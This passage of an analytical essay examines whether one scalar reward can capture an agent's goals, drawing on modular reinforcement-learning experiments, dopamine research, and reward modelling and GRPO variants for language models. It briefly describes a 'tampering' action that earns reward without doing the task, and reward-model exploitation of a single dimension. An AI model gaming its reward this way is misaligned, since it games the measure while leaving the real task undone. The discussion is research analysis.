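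Defenders of completeness can point out that gaps in preferences may leave an agent worse off. A council that sees no reason to prefer either a park or a court might swap a park with a bench for a court, and later swap the court for a park without a bench. But it can avoid this loss by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse than that.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution also violates completeness, because it produces organisms such as grass and grasshoppers without ranking one above the other. They see the self-persistence of living things as a goal that no complete ranking captures. The example shows that adaptation can proceed without a complete ranking. It is weaker evidence about agents with their own goals, since a grasshopper can have complete preferences about food and shelter even though nothing ranks it against grass.

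More observations help with incomparable values only when they show in what respect to compare the options. If the agent learns that its owner wants something to reach a high shelf, it can compare the stick and the billiard ball, and a single reward can depend on that context. But if the council knows all the facts about the court and the park and still has no preference, more observations won't give it one.

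## Experiments on learning agents and evidence from brains

Two ways of setting up rewards can have the same best policy but differ in how quickly an agent learns it by trial and error, or whether it learns it at all. Most of the proofs compare finished policies, so they leave out this difference. Experiments can measure it, but they can't show that one number is unable to express a goal, because an agent that fails may just have learned badly.

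*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes an agent that earns reward by satisfying internal needs. One of its actions, tampering, also earns this reward but does nothing for the task. The reward from satisfying a need is capped, so the best policy tampers only once or twice per episode and still solves the task. But PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed to learn the task, which looking only at the best policy would not have predicted.

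### Four needs in a grid world

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two agents that had to keep four bodily reserves near a target level of 5. One agent had a single combined reward, and the other was made of four sub-agents, one for each reserve.

The agents moved around a grid with four different resources, one near each corner of a square. Standing near a resource raised the matching reserve, and every reserve fell by 0.004 per step. An agent that stayed in one corner would fill one reserve while the other three ran down. All the reserves started at 0.5, and each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

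The single agent's reward came from a formula that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published in 2014 as a model of animal motivation. The formula first computes a "drive", which measures how far the body is from its targets. With the settings in this experiment, the drive is

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is the distance between one reserve and its target. The reward for a step is the amount by which D falls.

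Suppose food is 4 below its target, water is 1 below, and the other two reserves are on target. D is then √257, or about 16.03. If a meal brings food to 3 below its target, D falls to about 9.06 and the reward is 6.98. If a drink instead brings water to its target, D falls only to 16 and the reward is 0.03, so the formula gives by far the most reward for easing the worst need.

In the other agent, each sub-agent received a reward only for its own need. With only one need, the drive is d², so the meal would earn the food sub-agent 7 and the drink would earn the water sub-agent 1. Each sub-agent learned to estimate the future reward each possible move would bring it. The agent added the four estimates for each move and took the move with the highest total, apart from occasional random moves.

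Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The single agent and every sub-agent saw the nearby part of all four resource maps and the level of all four reserves, so missing information can't explain the single agent's difficulties. The single agent therefore had what the 2011 reply calls for, which is one reward with everything else supplied through the senses.

Learning agents usually make random moves at first, to discover options they would otherwise miss. Dulberg and colleagues phased these moves out over periods of 1 to 10,000 steps. The single agent did better with longer periods. The modular agent did about equally well however short the period was, and with almost no random moves it matched or beat the best single agents. It also settled near the targets sooner, while the single agent at first overshot them.

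Halfway through the agents' lives, the researchers fixed the fourth reserve at 20, a level neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept its other three reserves steady, but the single agent's other reserves moved away from their targets and did not clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the sub-agents help one another explore. When the food sub-agent's preference prevails, the water sub-agent learns from places it would not have chosen. In a follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), the team tested modular agents in a variety of environments. The agents again explored without a separate mechanism for it, coped with changes in the environment, and continued to do well as the number of needs grew. The team attributes the last result partly to more efficient internal representations.

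### How fair the comparison was

If anything, the settings favoured the single agent, because the researchers searched for the discount factor that worked best for it (0.5) and used the same value for the modular agent.

The two agents did not have quite the same goal, however. The four sub-agents' rewards add up to the fall in d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄², which is a different drive from the single agent's. The difference becomes large once the fourth reserve is stuck at 20, which is 15 away from its target. Suppose the other two reserves are on target and a meal raises food from 1 below its target to the target. The single agent's drive falls from √(15⁴ + 1) to √(15⁴), for a reward of about 0.002. The food sub-agent receives 1, as the single agent would have if the fourth reserve had also been on target.

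The published formula therefore almost eliminated the single agent's reward for looking after its remaining needs. A single reward based on the sum of the squares would not have done so. This part of the experiment is good evidence against using this formula when one of the body's reserves is beyond recovery, but weak evidence against combining rewards in general. The exploration result is more persuasive, although the difference between the formulas affects it too.

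Part of the advantage could also come from dividing up the network, regardless of the rewards. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* compared modular and undivided networks on navigation tasks. The undivided networks needed ten times as much training to learn how much weight to give their observations, and even then they did worse on unfamiliar versions of the tasks.

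Separate sub-agents can also do worse than a single agent. In the standard method that Dulberg and colleagues used, each sub-agent values a move as if it would choose every later move itself. For example, a hall might have four rooms around it, each containing a prize of 1 for a different sub-agent. Entering a room takes one step, returning to the hall takes another, and the discount factor is 0.9.

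If the agent waits in the hall for a step, each sub-agent values this at 0.9, because it calculates value as if the agent will enter its room next. The total is 3.6. If the agent enters the first room, that room's sub-agent values the move at 1. Each of the other three values it at 0.9², or 0.81, because the agent would have to return to the hall before entering that sub-agent's room. The total is 3.43. The agent therefore waits, and for the same reason it waits at every later step and never collects a prize. An agent that had correctly learned to maximise the sum of the four rewards would collect them all.

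A discount factor of 0.5 produces the same trap, since waiting is then worth 2 and entering a room is worth 1.75. The modular agents in the grid world evidently avoided it, but the example shows that adding up separately learned estimates, even if it speeds up learning, can lead to a different policy from the one a combined reward would favour.

### Robots with many rewards

Engineers who train robots in simulation typically add up many reward terms, some for the task and others for moving smoothly or saving energy. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) tested whether keeping the terms separate during learning would help.

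Algorithms such as PPO improve a policy in small steps, each based on the gradient, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises reward fastest. When rewards are kept separate, each term has its own gradient, and two gradients can conflict. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the task and (−1, 1) for the energy term. Their sum is (0, 1), so a step in that direction makes no progress on the task. Munn and colleagues remove the part of the energy gradient that works against the task, which leaves (0, 1). The new sum is (1, 1), which improves performance on the task and still raises the total reward.

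They compared their method with ordinary PPO on 13 standard tasks, with ten runs per task. It earned more reward on ten of the tasks, and the average gain over all 13 was 4.6%. On a task with a simulated humanoid, the average reward rose from about 277 to 330. The method did significantly better than PPO on four tasks and significantly worse on one, in the statistical sense. It tended to help more on tasks where the gradients conflicted more.

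Engineers had already tuned the rewards in the standard tasks to suit PPO, so the researchers also built two harder tasks. In one, a humanoid had to run while meeting up to four additional requirements, such as stride length or hip height. In the other, it had to throw a ball while meeting up to six. The method improved running by about 80% but throwing by only 2.6%. Ordinary PPO often learned behaviour that satisfied one term of the reward and neglected the rest.

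Munn and colleagues then took their method apart to see which pieces mattered.

| Change from ordinary PPO | 13 standard tasks | Two harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates for each reward | +2.1% | −12.0% |
| Separate estimates, conflicts removed, all terms equal | +4.8% | −17.3% |
| Separate estimates, conflicts removed, task terms first | +4.6% | +41.2% |

Estimating each reward separately, with nothing else changed, helped little and hurt performance on the harder tasks. The large gain came from giving the task terms priority when gradients conflicted, which uses knowledge from the designer that the plain sum does not contain. The study therefore supports separate rewards mainly as a way for designers to add such knowledge. The researchers tuned one setting, which controls how randomly the agent acts, for each method and task, so poor tuning of the competing methods probably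 doesn't explain the gain. The method made each training step up to 54% slower.

Work on image generation supports separate estimates more directly. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that an image generator trained with three rewards did better on all three when each reward had its own estimate than when they shared one. This may be because the rewards have different scales and interfere with one another when the network predicts them together.

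### A weight that stops one agent and not the other

*VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the claim of equivalence itself. It first proves that the equivalence holds for a fixed policy. If future reward is estimated separately for each signal and the estimates are added with fixed weights, the result is the same as if the signals had been added with those weights at every step and a single estimate made from the total. Unlike the estimates of the sub-agents in the hall, these all assume the policy that the agent actually follows, so they add up correctly.

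The proof requires exact estimates, which a learning agent never has. In one of their experiments, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a matching slot without touching a nearby obstacle. It receives a task reward of 5 when the block is in place and −1 otherwise, and a safety reward that falls from 0 to −5 as the agent or the block gets close to the obstacle. One version of the agent estimates the two rewards separately and then adds them, with a weight on safety, while the other adds them first and estimates only the total.

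With safety weights of 0.1 and 1, the two versions reached similar success rates, although the one with separate estimates learned more steadily. With a weight of 5 or more, the version with a combined reward almost never succeeded. The version with separate estimates did only moderately worse at 5 and still made progress at 10. A larger weight makes the obstacle matter more, but according to the proof, this effect should be the same for both versions. Saxena and colleagues conjecture that separate estimates are easier to learn because the weight doesn't affect them, whereas the combined version has to learn a total in which the penalty is much larger than the task reward.

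The comparison is flawed because only the version with separate estimates had a cap on its estimate of the task reward. The cap lowers the apparent value of finishing the task, which might make that version give up sooner, but a cap can also stabilize learning. The experiment shows that two designs with nearly the same goal on paper can behave very differently in practice, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from separating the estimates.

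### Extra signals that the agent only predicts

Another experiment in *VADAR* tests something close to the arrangement in the 2011 reply. A simulated robot has to place a pan in a sink, put a sponge in the pan and turn on the tap, which can take up to 1,200 steps. Its reward depends only on whether it has finished. Further signals indicate whether it has completed each of five subgoals, such as lifting the pan.

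Saxena and colleagues trained a network to predict, for every subgoal, the reward the robot would receive if that subgoal were the whole task. The policy used only the prediction for the final goal, so it had the same objective as an ordinary agent whose network predicted only the final reward. Yet it did much better than the ordinary agent on this and two other long kitchen tasks. Because the policy didn't maximise the subgoal rewards, they can only have helped by improving the prediction of the final reward.

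To explain this, Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that near events are easier to predict than distant ones. A robot that has never finished the task gets no useful feedback from the final reward, but it can already learn which movements lead to a pan in the sink. Because one network makes all the predictions, it can also use what it learns about the pan to predict the final result.

They also tested the predictions without training the policy further. A fixed policy proposed four possible moves at a time, and the network chose the one with the highest predicted value. In a task of arranging a tea tray, this raised the success rate from 23% to 55%, while a second network, trained only on the final reward, left it at 23%. In a task of hanging up a tool, the success rate was 32% without either network, 77% with the first and 44% with the second. After only a little training, however, the second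 network was ahead on the tool task. The first network's choices in this test also used the predictions for unfinished subgoals, so the test shows that it had learned useful things about the task, but not that one prediction was enough.

These results give the 2011 reply some support, because signals outside the reward can be very useful to an agent that maximises only one number. But supplying those signals is not enough. The ordinary agent's observations already described the simulated kitchen, so it could in principle have worked out whether the pan was in the sink. Nothing in its training specifically encouraged this until the designers made the network predict the subgoals. The kitchen robot that receives only a total reward, with cleanliness and safety scores among its observations, is in a similar position.

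An agent that received the sum of all the subgoal rewards failed to learn the harder kitchen tasks. The full method learned them. It estimates the subgoals separately and changes their weights as the robot makes progress, so the two agents differed in more than the stage at which they added the signals together.

### A single drive in the brain

Keramati and Gutkin's formula was meant to describe animals. In their model, the reward for a drink depends on the state of the body. If water is the only need and the drive is d², where d is the distance from the target water level, a drink of one unit earns 5 when the animal is 3 units short. It earns −1 when the animal has exactly enough water, because it takes the animal past the target.

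This is the same as setting the reward equal to the change in utility, where utility is the negative of the drive. An animal that followed the model would therefore have many needs but only one reward.

The formula is a hypothesis about what the animal's reward is. Brain recordings give more direct evidence about how the animal learns from that reward. According to the best-known theory, neurons that release dopamine signal a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. They fire in a burst after an unexpected treat and fire less when an expected treat doesn't arrive. In the theory's original form, all these neurons signal the same number.

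Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* that the original prediction-error account of dopamine is probably too simple. Dopamine also rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward, responds to sights and movements, and influences which action the animal takes. They keep the idea of a prediction error but think it needs refining.

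Hamidi and Deacon cite a 2024 study of dopamine neurons as evidence against a single reward. In recordings from animals in a complex environment, the neurons differed widely in the features they responded to. To explain this, the study proposes that each neuron calculates a prediction error from only some of the features the animal uses to predict reward.

Suppose an animal's expectation of reward has two parts, one based on a light and the other on its own running speed. The light comes on, which raises the first part by 0.6, just as the animal slows down, which lowers the second part by 0.2. A neuron that tracks only the light signals +0.6, and one that tracks only speed signals −0.2, which add up to the overall error of +0.4. The two signals have opposite signs, although both neurons help to predict the same reward. The recordings fit this explanation quite well, because the neurons responded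 more alike when the reward arrived.

*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* found that dopamine signals in one part of the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, responded specifically to visual features, which is another pattern the model predicts. That part receives input from the visual cortex and responds to images even before training. The responses could instead come from another visual area, the superior colliculus, so the finding is consistent with the model but does not confirm it.

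*Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* uses a computer model to show that dopamine could carry several usable error signals to the striatum at once. Whether real brains use dopamine this way is an open question. Even if they do, the errors need not correspond to separate rewards, because a network with many outputs can receive a separate correction for each output while it learns a single task.

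### Separate signals from the gut

Evidence about the body's own signals bears more directly on the question of separate rewards. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* that the signal that makes food reinforcing arises inside the body during digestion, without the animal's awareness. Taste would then be mainly a cue that this signal is coming. The article is theoretical and draws on other people's experiments.

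*Rethinking Appetite*, a researcher's first-person account, describes experiments in which nutrients still acted as a reward when delivered straight into the intestine, where the animals could not taste them. Imaging of living nerve cells showed that fats and sugars activate different sets of neurons in the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain. According to Neuroscience News' *Gut-Brain Network for Sugar and Fat Cravings Discovered*, activating both circuits at once in mice significantly increased dopamine release and led to overeating.

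These pathways start out separate, but both drive dopamine release in the midbrain. This is roughly what one would expect if the brain combined several signals into one reward, with fat and sugar adding to the same total. It doesn't prove that the brain does this, because dopamine neurons differ and an overall rise in dopamine could hide separate signals.

### Whether this variety refutes a single reward

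Hamidi and Deacon cite the dopamine neurons, the bodily pathways and the modular agents as empirical support for keeping objectives separate. Vamplew and colleagues similarly argue that no single reward could combine pain and hunger, because pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days.

Hamidi and Deacon accept the reply that how many signals there are does not settle whether one number is enough, because any fixed rule that combines them into one drive still yields one number. A single drive can also account for timing, because it can rise steeply at the first injury and slowly over a day without food. An animal acting to lower that drive would deal with the injury at once and eat later.

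But if the rule can take any form, almost any behaviour will fit some drive, and the reply is open to Glukhov's objection to counting every motive as reward. Keramati and Gutkin's formula avoids this objection because it is specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, with the settings used in the grid world, it implies that an animal with one reserve very far from its target would gain almost nothing from maintaining the others.

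Recordings of neurons alone can't show whether an animal's behaviour maximises a single quantity. A brain could learn from a thousand different error signals and still maximise one quantity, or learn from one uniform signal and make choices that no single utility function fits. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the animal's reserves, offer it choices between certain and uncertain amounts of food and water, and check whether its choices satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

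## Several criteria and one reward in language-model training

Developers of language models usually turn many judgements into one number. People, or other models, compare two answers to the same prompt. The developers then fit a reward model that scores each answer, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. They then train the language model to write answers with higher scores.

Most reward models link scores to choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted share of people who prefer A is

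1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. It predicts that two thirds of people prefer A when A's score is higher by 0.69, and three quarters when it is higher by 1.10. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best predict people's choices.

### Three answers in a circle

Suppose three people rank three answers. Ann's order is A, B, C. Ben's is B, C, A, and Cleo's is C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

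To match these shares, A must score 0.69 more than B, B must score 0.69 more than C, and C must score 0.69 more than A. The three gaps would add up to 2.08. But for any scores at all,

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

so no scores fit. The best the reward model can do is to give all three answers the same score and predict an even split every time.

Each person's ranking is consistent here, and the transitivity axiom fails only when someone pools the rankings. If the reward model also receives the name of the person asking, one score per answer can follow Ann's ranking for Ann and Ben's for Ben, much as the 2011 reply suggests. But if all three people must get the same answer, somebody has to decide whose ranking counts.

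It is hard to say how often such circles occur. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for them in comparisons of finished language models, using performance measures such as accuracy and running time as the voters. It found at least one circle in 51 of 57 subjects. However, the search covered every set of three measures out of six, so finding one circle per subject was not difficult. Performance measures may also disagree more than people do.

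People may also be unable to choose between two answers, and developers commonly discard such comparisons. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, instead let the judge label two options as incomparable, which they treat as evidence that the options conflict on different objectives, such as speed and safety in driving. Their method infers several rewards from these labels, but this makes fitting harder. They prove that no model with the properties they want has a convex loss, which would guarantee that gradual improvement doesn't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

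### Finer detail and visible disagreement

A reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called its representation, and calculates the score from that list, so two answers with the same representation get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show how this affects the fit.

In the example, three answers form the circle above and differ in two yes-or-no features. A has only the first feature, B has only the second, and C has both. A reward model that uses only the first feature gives A and C the same score, so it predicts an even split between them, although two thirds of people prefer C. A model that uses both features can give all three answers different scores, but no scores fit the whole circle.

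Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable error into error from merging answers that people treat differently and error from conflicting preferences, which the representation distinguishes but no single score can fit. A more detailed representation reduces the error from merging and tends to increase the error from conflicting preferences. In the example, one rises by as much as the other falls, because both models do best by predicting an even split for every pair.

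In tests on data that included ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A reward model can ignore added features, so they can't raise the lowest error it could reach. If more detail raises the total error, the cause must be how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores.

The proof does show that a better representation cannot remove the disagreement. Avoiding a separate reward model doesn't remove it either. Dong and colleagues prove a similar result for direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

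### When everyone prefers the lower-scoring answer

Disagreement can also lead a reward model to reverse a preference that everybody shares. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a broad class of fitting methods, including the Bradley–Terry one, can produce such reversals even when the fit is optimal. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) builds on this proof and studies linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features.

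A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the features are length and accuracy. Everyone prefers the more accurate of two equally long answers. Three quarters of people like long answers, and the rest dislike length so much that they reject a longer answer even if it is more accurate. The data contain three kinds of comparison:

| Number of pairs | Extra length of first answer | Extra accuracy of first answer | Share who prefer it |
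|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The best-fitting weights are about 1.02 for length and −0.91 for accuracy. They give the less accurate answer in the last pair the higher score, although everyone prefers the more accurate one.

The comparisons in the first row suggest a weight of about 1.10 per unit of length. A two-unit difference would then add 2.20 to the reward, which predicts that 90% of people prefer the longer answer. Only 75% do, because the same quarter of people dislike length however large the difference is. The fitted reward cancels the excess with a negative weight on accuracy, and the one unanimous pair has too little influence to prevent this. Weights of 1 on both features would have ranked every pair as the majority did, so a suitable linear reward existed but the fitting method did not find it.

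In other cases no suitable linear reward exists. Suppose three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the answer with value 2 first, and a negative weight ranks the answer with value 0 first. The middle answer can never rank above both others, even if it is everyone's favourite. A linear model with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 answers, unless their features happen to line up, for example with three answers on one line. Real reward models have to score far more answers than they have features, and most rankings of that many answers are impossible.

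Nasipuri and colleagues cite a proof that the fitted model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of difference between answers evenly. The comparisons in the table do not meet this condition. Even with balanced data, the model may still go against the majority.

Their own remedy adds a separate correction to each answer's score and keeps the sum of the corrections as small as possible. Suppose everyone ranks the middle answer first, then the one with value 2, then the one with value 0. With a weight of 1, adding 1.001 to the middle answer's score is enough to produce this ranking. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method ignores some of them, but never a unanimous one.

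For m answers, the corrections never need to total more than about m²/4 times the smallest gap the designer requires between scores. Ignoring the features and spacing the scores evenly would require this total. The more serious drawback is that each correction applies to only one answer, so it can't help score a new one. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also penalise the weights for comparisons they get wrong without the corrections. This increases the total correction but gives better weights, which are the only part used after training.

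They tested this on 500 questions. For each question, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. The ordinary fit reversed 17.51% of the majority and unanimous preferences, and 2.24% of the unanimous ones. The new method reversed 1.39% and 0.44%, in about a quarter of the computing time. These percentages cover the same preferences the researchers used to fit the weights, so they don't show how well the weights rank new answers.

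None of this counts against using one number. In the example with length and accuracy, a reward model that could give each answer its own score would have ranked all the pairs correctly.

### Keeping several dimensions apart

Developers often train language models with GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

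Adding up several rewards before this step can hide differences between them. *GDPO* (2026) gives the example of one pair of answers with total rewards of 0 and 1, and another pair with totals of 0 and 2. After the division, both pairs have the same values, so an answer that meets two criteria may get no more credit than one that meets a single criterion. Rescaling each reward separately before adding them avoids this.

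*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a preference model that can represent circles. The model is like three dials, and every answer has a position on each. On any dial, an answer beats those less than half a turn behind it, so three evenly spaced answers form a circle, each beating the one behind it. The dials are meant to capture different aspects of quality, such as accuracy and fluency.

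During training, the language model writes eight answers to each prompt. For each criterion, the method averages how strongly an answer beats each of the other seven, then rescales these averages so that every criterion has the same spread. It adds the three results, with weights that depend on the prompt, and uses the total in place of GRPO's usual result. The criteria are therefore combined into one number, but that number depends on the other answers in the group, so it isn't a fixed reward for the answer.

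The method also tracks how much each dial contributes to the differences between answers. If one dial's share rises too far above its initial level, the method reduces that dial's weight and keeps the language model closer to its original behaviour.

Umer and colleagues compared this method with GRPO using an ordinary reward model. Both started from the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and both reward sources were trained on the same preference data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers and a correction offsets its bias toward long ones, the new method won 56.51% of comparisons and GRPO won 41.92%. The new method's answers were also shorter, at 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 1,893.

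With only one dial, the new method won 44.21%, so most of the gain came from having several dials. That share of the gain includes the effect of the monitor, which does nothing with one dial. Turning the monitor off lowered the win rate by 3.67 points. The comparison with GRPO probably favors the new method somewhat, because the researchers compared the two after three passes through the training data, and GRPO had done better earlier. They also used only one starting model and one set of preference data to train the reward models.

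Their theoretical claim about gaming is weaker than the experiment. They present a proof that the method rejects an answer that exploits one dimension at the expense of the others, and they say that any single reward favouring that answer would accept it. But the proof assumes that the weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed the weighted gain on the exploited one, which just means that the answer has a lower total. For example, with equal weights, an answer that gains 2 on one dimension and loses 1.5 and 1 on the others has a net loss of 0.5, and a single reward equal to the same total would reject it too. If the answer lost only 0.5 on each of the other dimensions, both the method and the single reward would accept it. The practical protection therefore has to come from the rescaling and the monitor.

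A preference model with one dial cannot represent an answer that beats all three members of a circle, because at least one of them is always ahead of it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding dials helps, but that for any fixed number of dials there is still some circle for which no answer can beat every member. They therefore add an ordinary score to the dials, so that a clearly better answer can win on the score alone. With one small model, this improved results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by a modest 1.23%.

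### Learning from error messages

When a program crashes, the error message often shows what went wrong, but training on pass or fail reduces it to a reward of 0. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model read the message. This is the closest working example of moving a signal from the reward into the sensory channel.

The model first attempts a programming problem, and the computer runs the attempt. The same model then receives the problem again with feedback, which includes any error message or failed test and, if one of its other attempts passed, that correct solution. The method calculates how likely the model would have been to choose each token of the original attempt given this feedback, without having it write a new program. Training then moves the model's choices without the feedback towards its choices with it.

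In one example, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is to leave out n. With this feedback, the model lowers the probability of the few tokens that set the end of the range and leaves the probabilities of most other tokens unchanged. GRPO would have penalised every token in the failed attempt equally.

The researchers tested the method on 131 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, using a model with 8 billion parameters. The model solved 48.8% of them when trained with the method, compared with 41.2% when trained with an improved version of GRPO. The method reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

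The training formula contains no scalar reward, but pass or fail still decides which attempts the model is given as correct solutions. Including these solutions improved results in a shorter comparison. Models given only error messages and test results reached 39.9%, those given only their own correct solutions reached 42.6%, and those given both reached 48.3%.

The researchers also tested a version that averaged the token-by-token corrections into one number per answer. It did worse than the full method but still beat GRPO, so some of the benefit came from using the feedback to calculate a better number, and the rest came from having more than one number. Very small models interpreted the feedback less reliably, and the smallest in one series did better when the researchers added GRPO's ordinary reward signal.

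It is unclear how much the correctness of the solutions matters. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained models in a similar way on mathematics problems and found that the worked solutions given to the models mostly didn't need to reach the right answer. But a larger model wrote those solutions, so even the wrong ones may have contained useful reasoning.

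In the 2011 reply, the agent still maximises one reward, and the other signals only inform it. Here the model instead imitates a better-informed version of itself, which reads the feedback along with an instruction to solve the problem correctly. The model therefore gets its goal partly in words, the method that Legg and Hutter rejected because a dog or a cat couldn't follow it.

### Whether the reward has really gone

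Imitating a better-informed version of oneself doesn't always increase reward. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove this with three possible answers worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose the model and its better-informed version choose them with these probabilities:

| | Worth 1 | Worth 0.5 | Worth 0 | Average reward |
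|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.400 |
| Better-informed version | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.525 |
| Model after a small step | 13% | 52% | 35% | 0.391 |

The step mainly takes probability away from the middle answer, and more of it goes to the worst answer than to the best. If the better-informed version stayed fixed, enough steps would bring the model up to 0.525. In practice that version changes as the model learns, so this isn't guaranteed. Agrawal and colleagues propose a different training formula that avoids the problem under standard assumptions. Their formula doesn't use the underlying reward, which may be unknown, but they still define success by it.

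In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) challenge Sutton's reward hypothesis. They point out that a redundant but correct answer and a compact one full of typos might both get a reward of 0.8. They train a model to produce the kind of answer that would receive a given piece of written feedback, so a user can later ask for an answer that deserves praise. The model clearly learned to follow the requested feedback. On one set of mathematics problems, it got 68.5% right when that feedback was positive and 17.1% when it was negative.

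After further training, the method averaged 38.7% on five mathematics tests, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%. The researchers still used numerical scores to help choose which feedback counted as positive. They prove that the policy they aim for when requesting praise is the best policy for a scalar reward, the logarithm of the probability of receiving that praise, with a penalty for departing from the original model. Their method shows that developers can train a model without giving it a reward, but it isn't a counterexample to the hypothesis that a reward can express the goal.

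### Training methods and the universal measure

A training method can't settle whether Legg and Hutter's definition is right, because Υ depends only on how an agent acts, not on whether it learned from error messages or from rewards. The success of GRPO doesn't support the definition either, since a reward can be useful in training without being part of what intelligence is.

The experiments with written feedback strengthen the complaint that Υ undervalues agents that learn their goals from instructions. Such agents already exist, since a model that writes good or bad answers depending on the feedback requested has taken its task from a sentence.

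Language models are also a possible test of whether capable agents need consistent preferences. When a model repeatedly chooses between pairs of options, its combined choices can form a circle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that the model may be switching between several consistent orderings, as if Ann, Ben and Cleo were taking turns to answer. A model whose preferences really were circular could still score well on Υ if it pursued the rewards it was offered.
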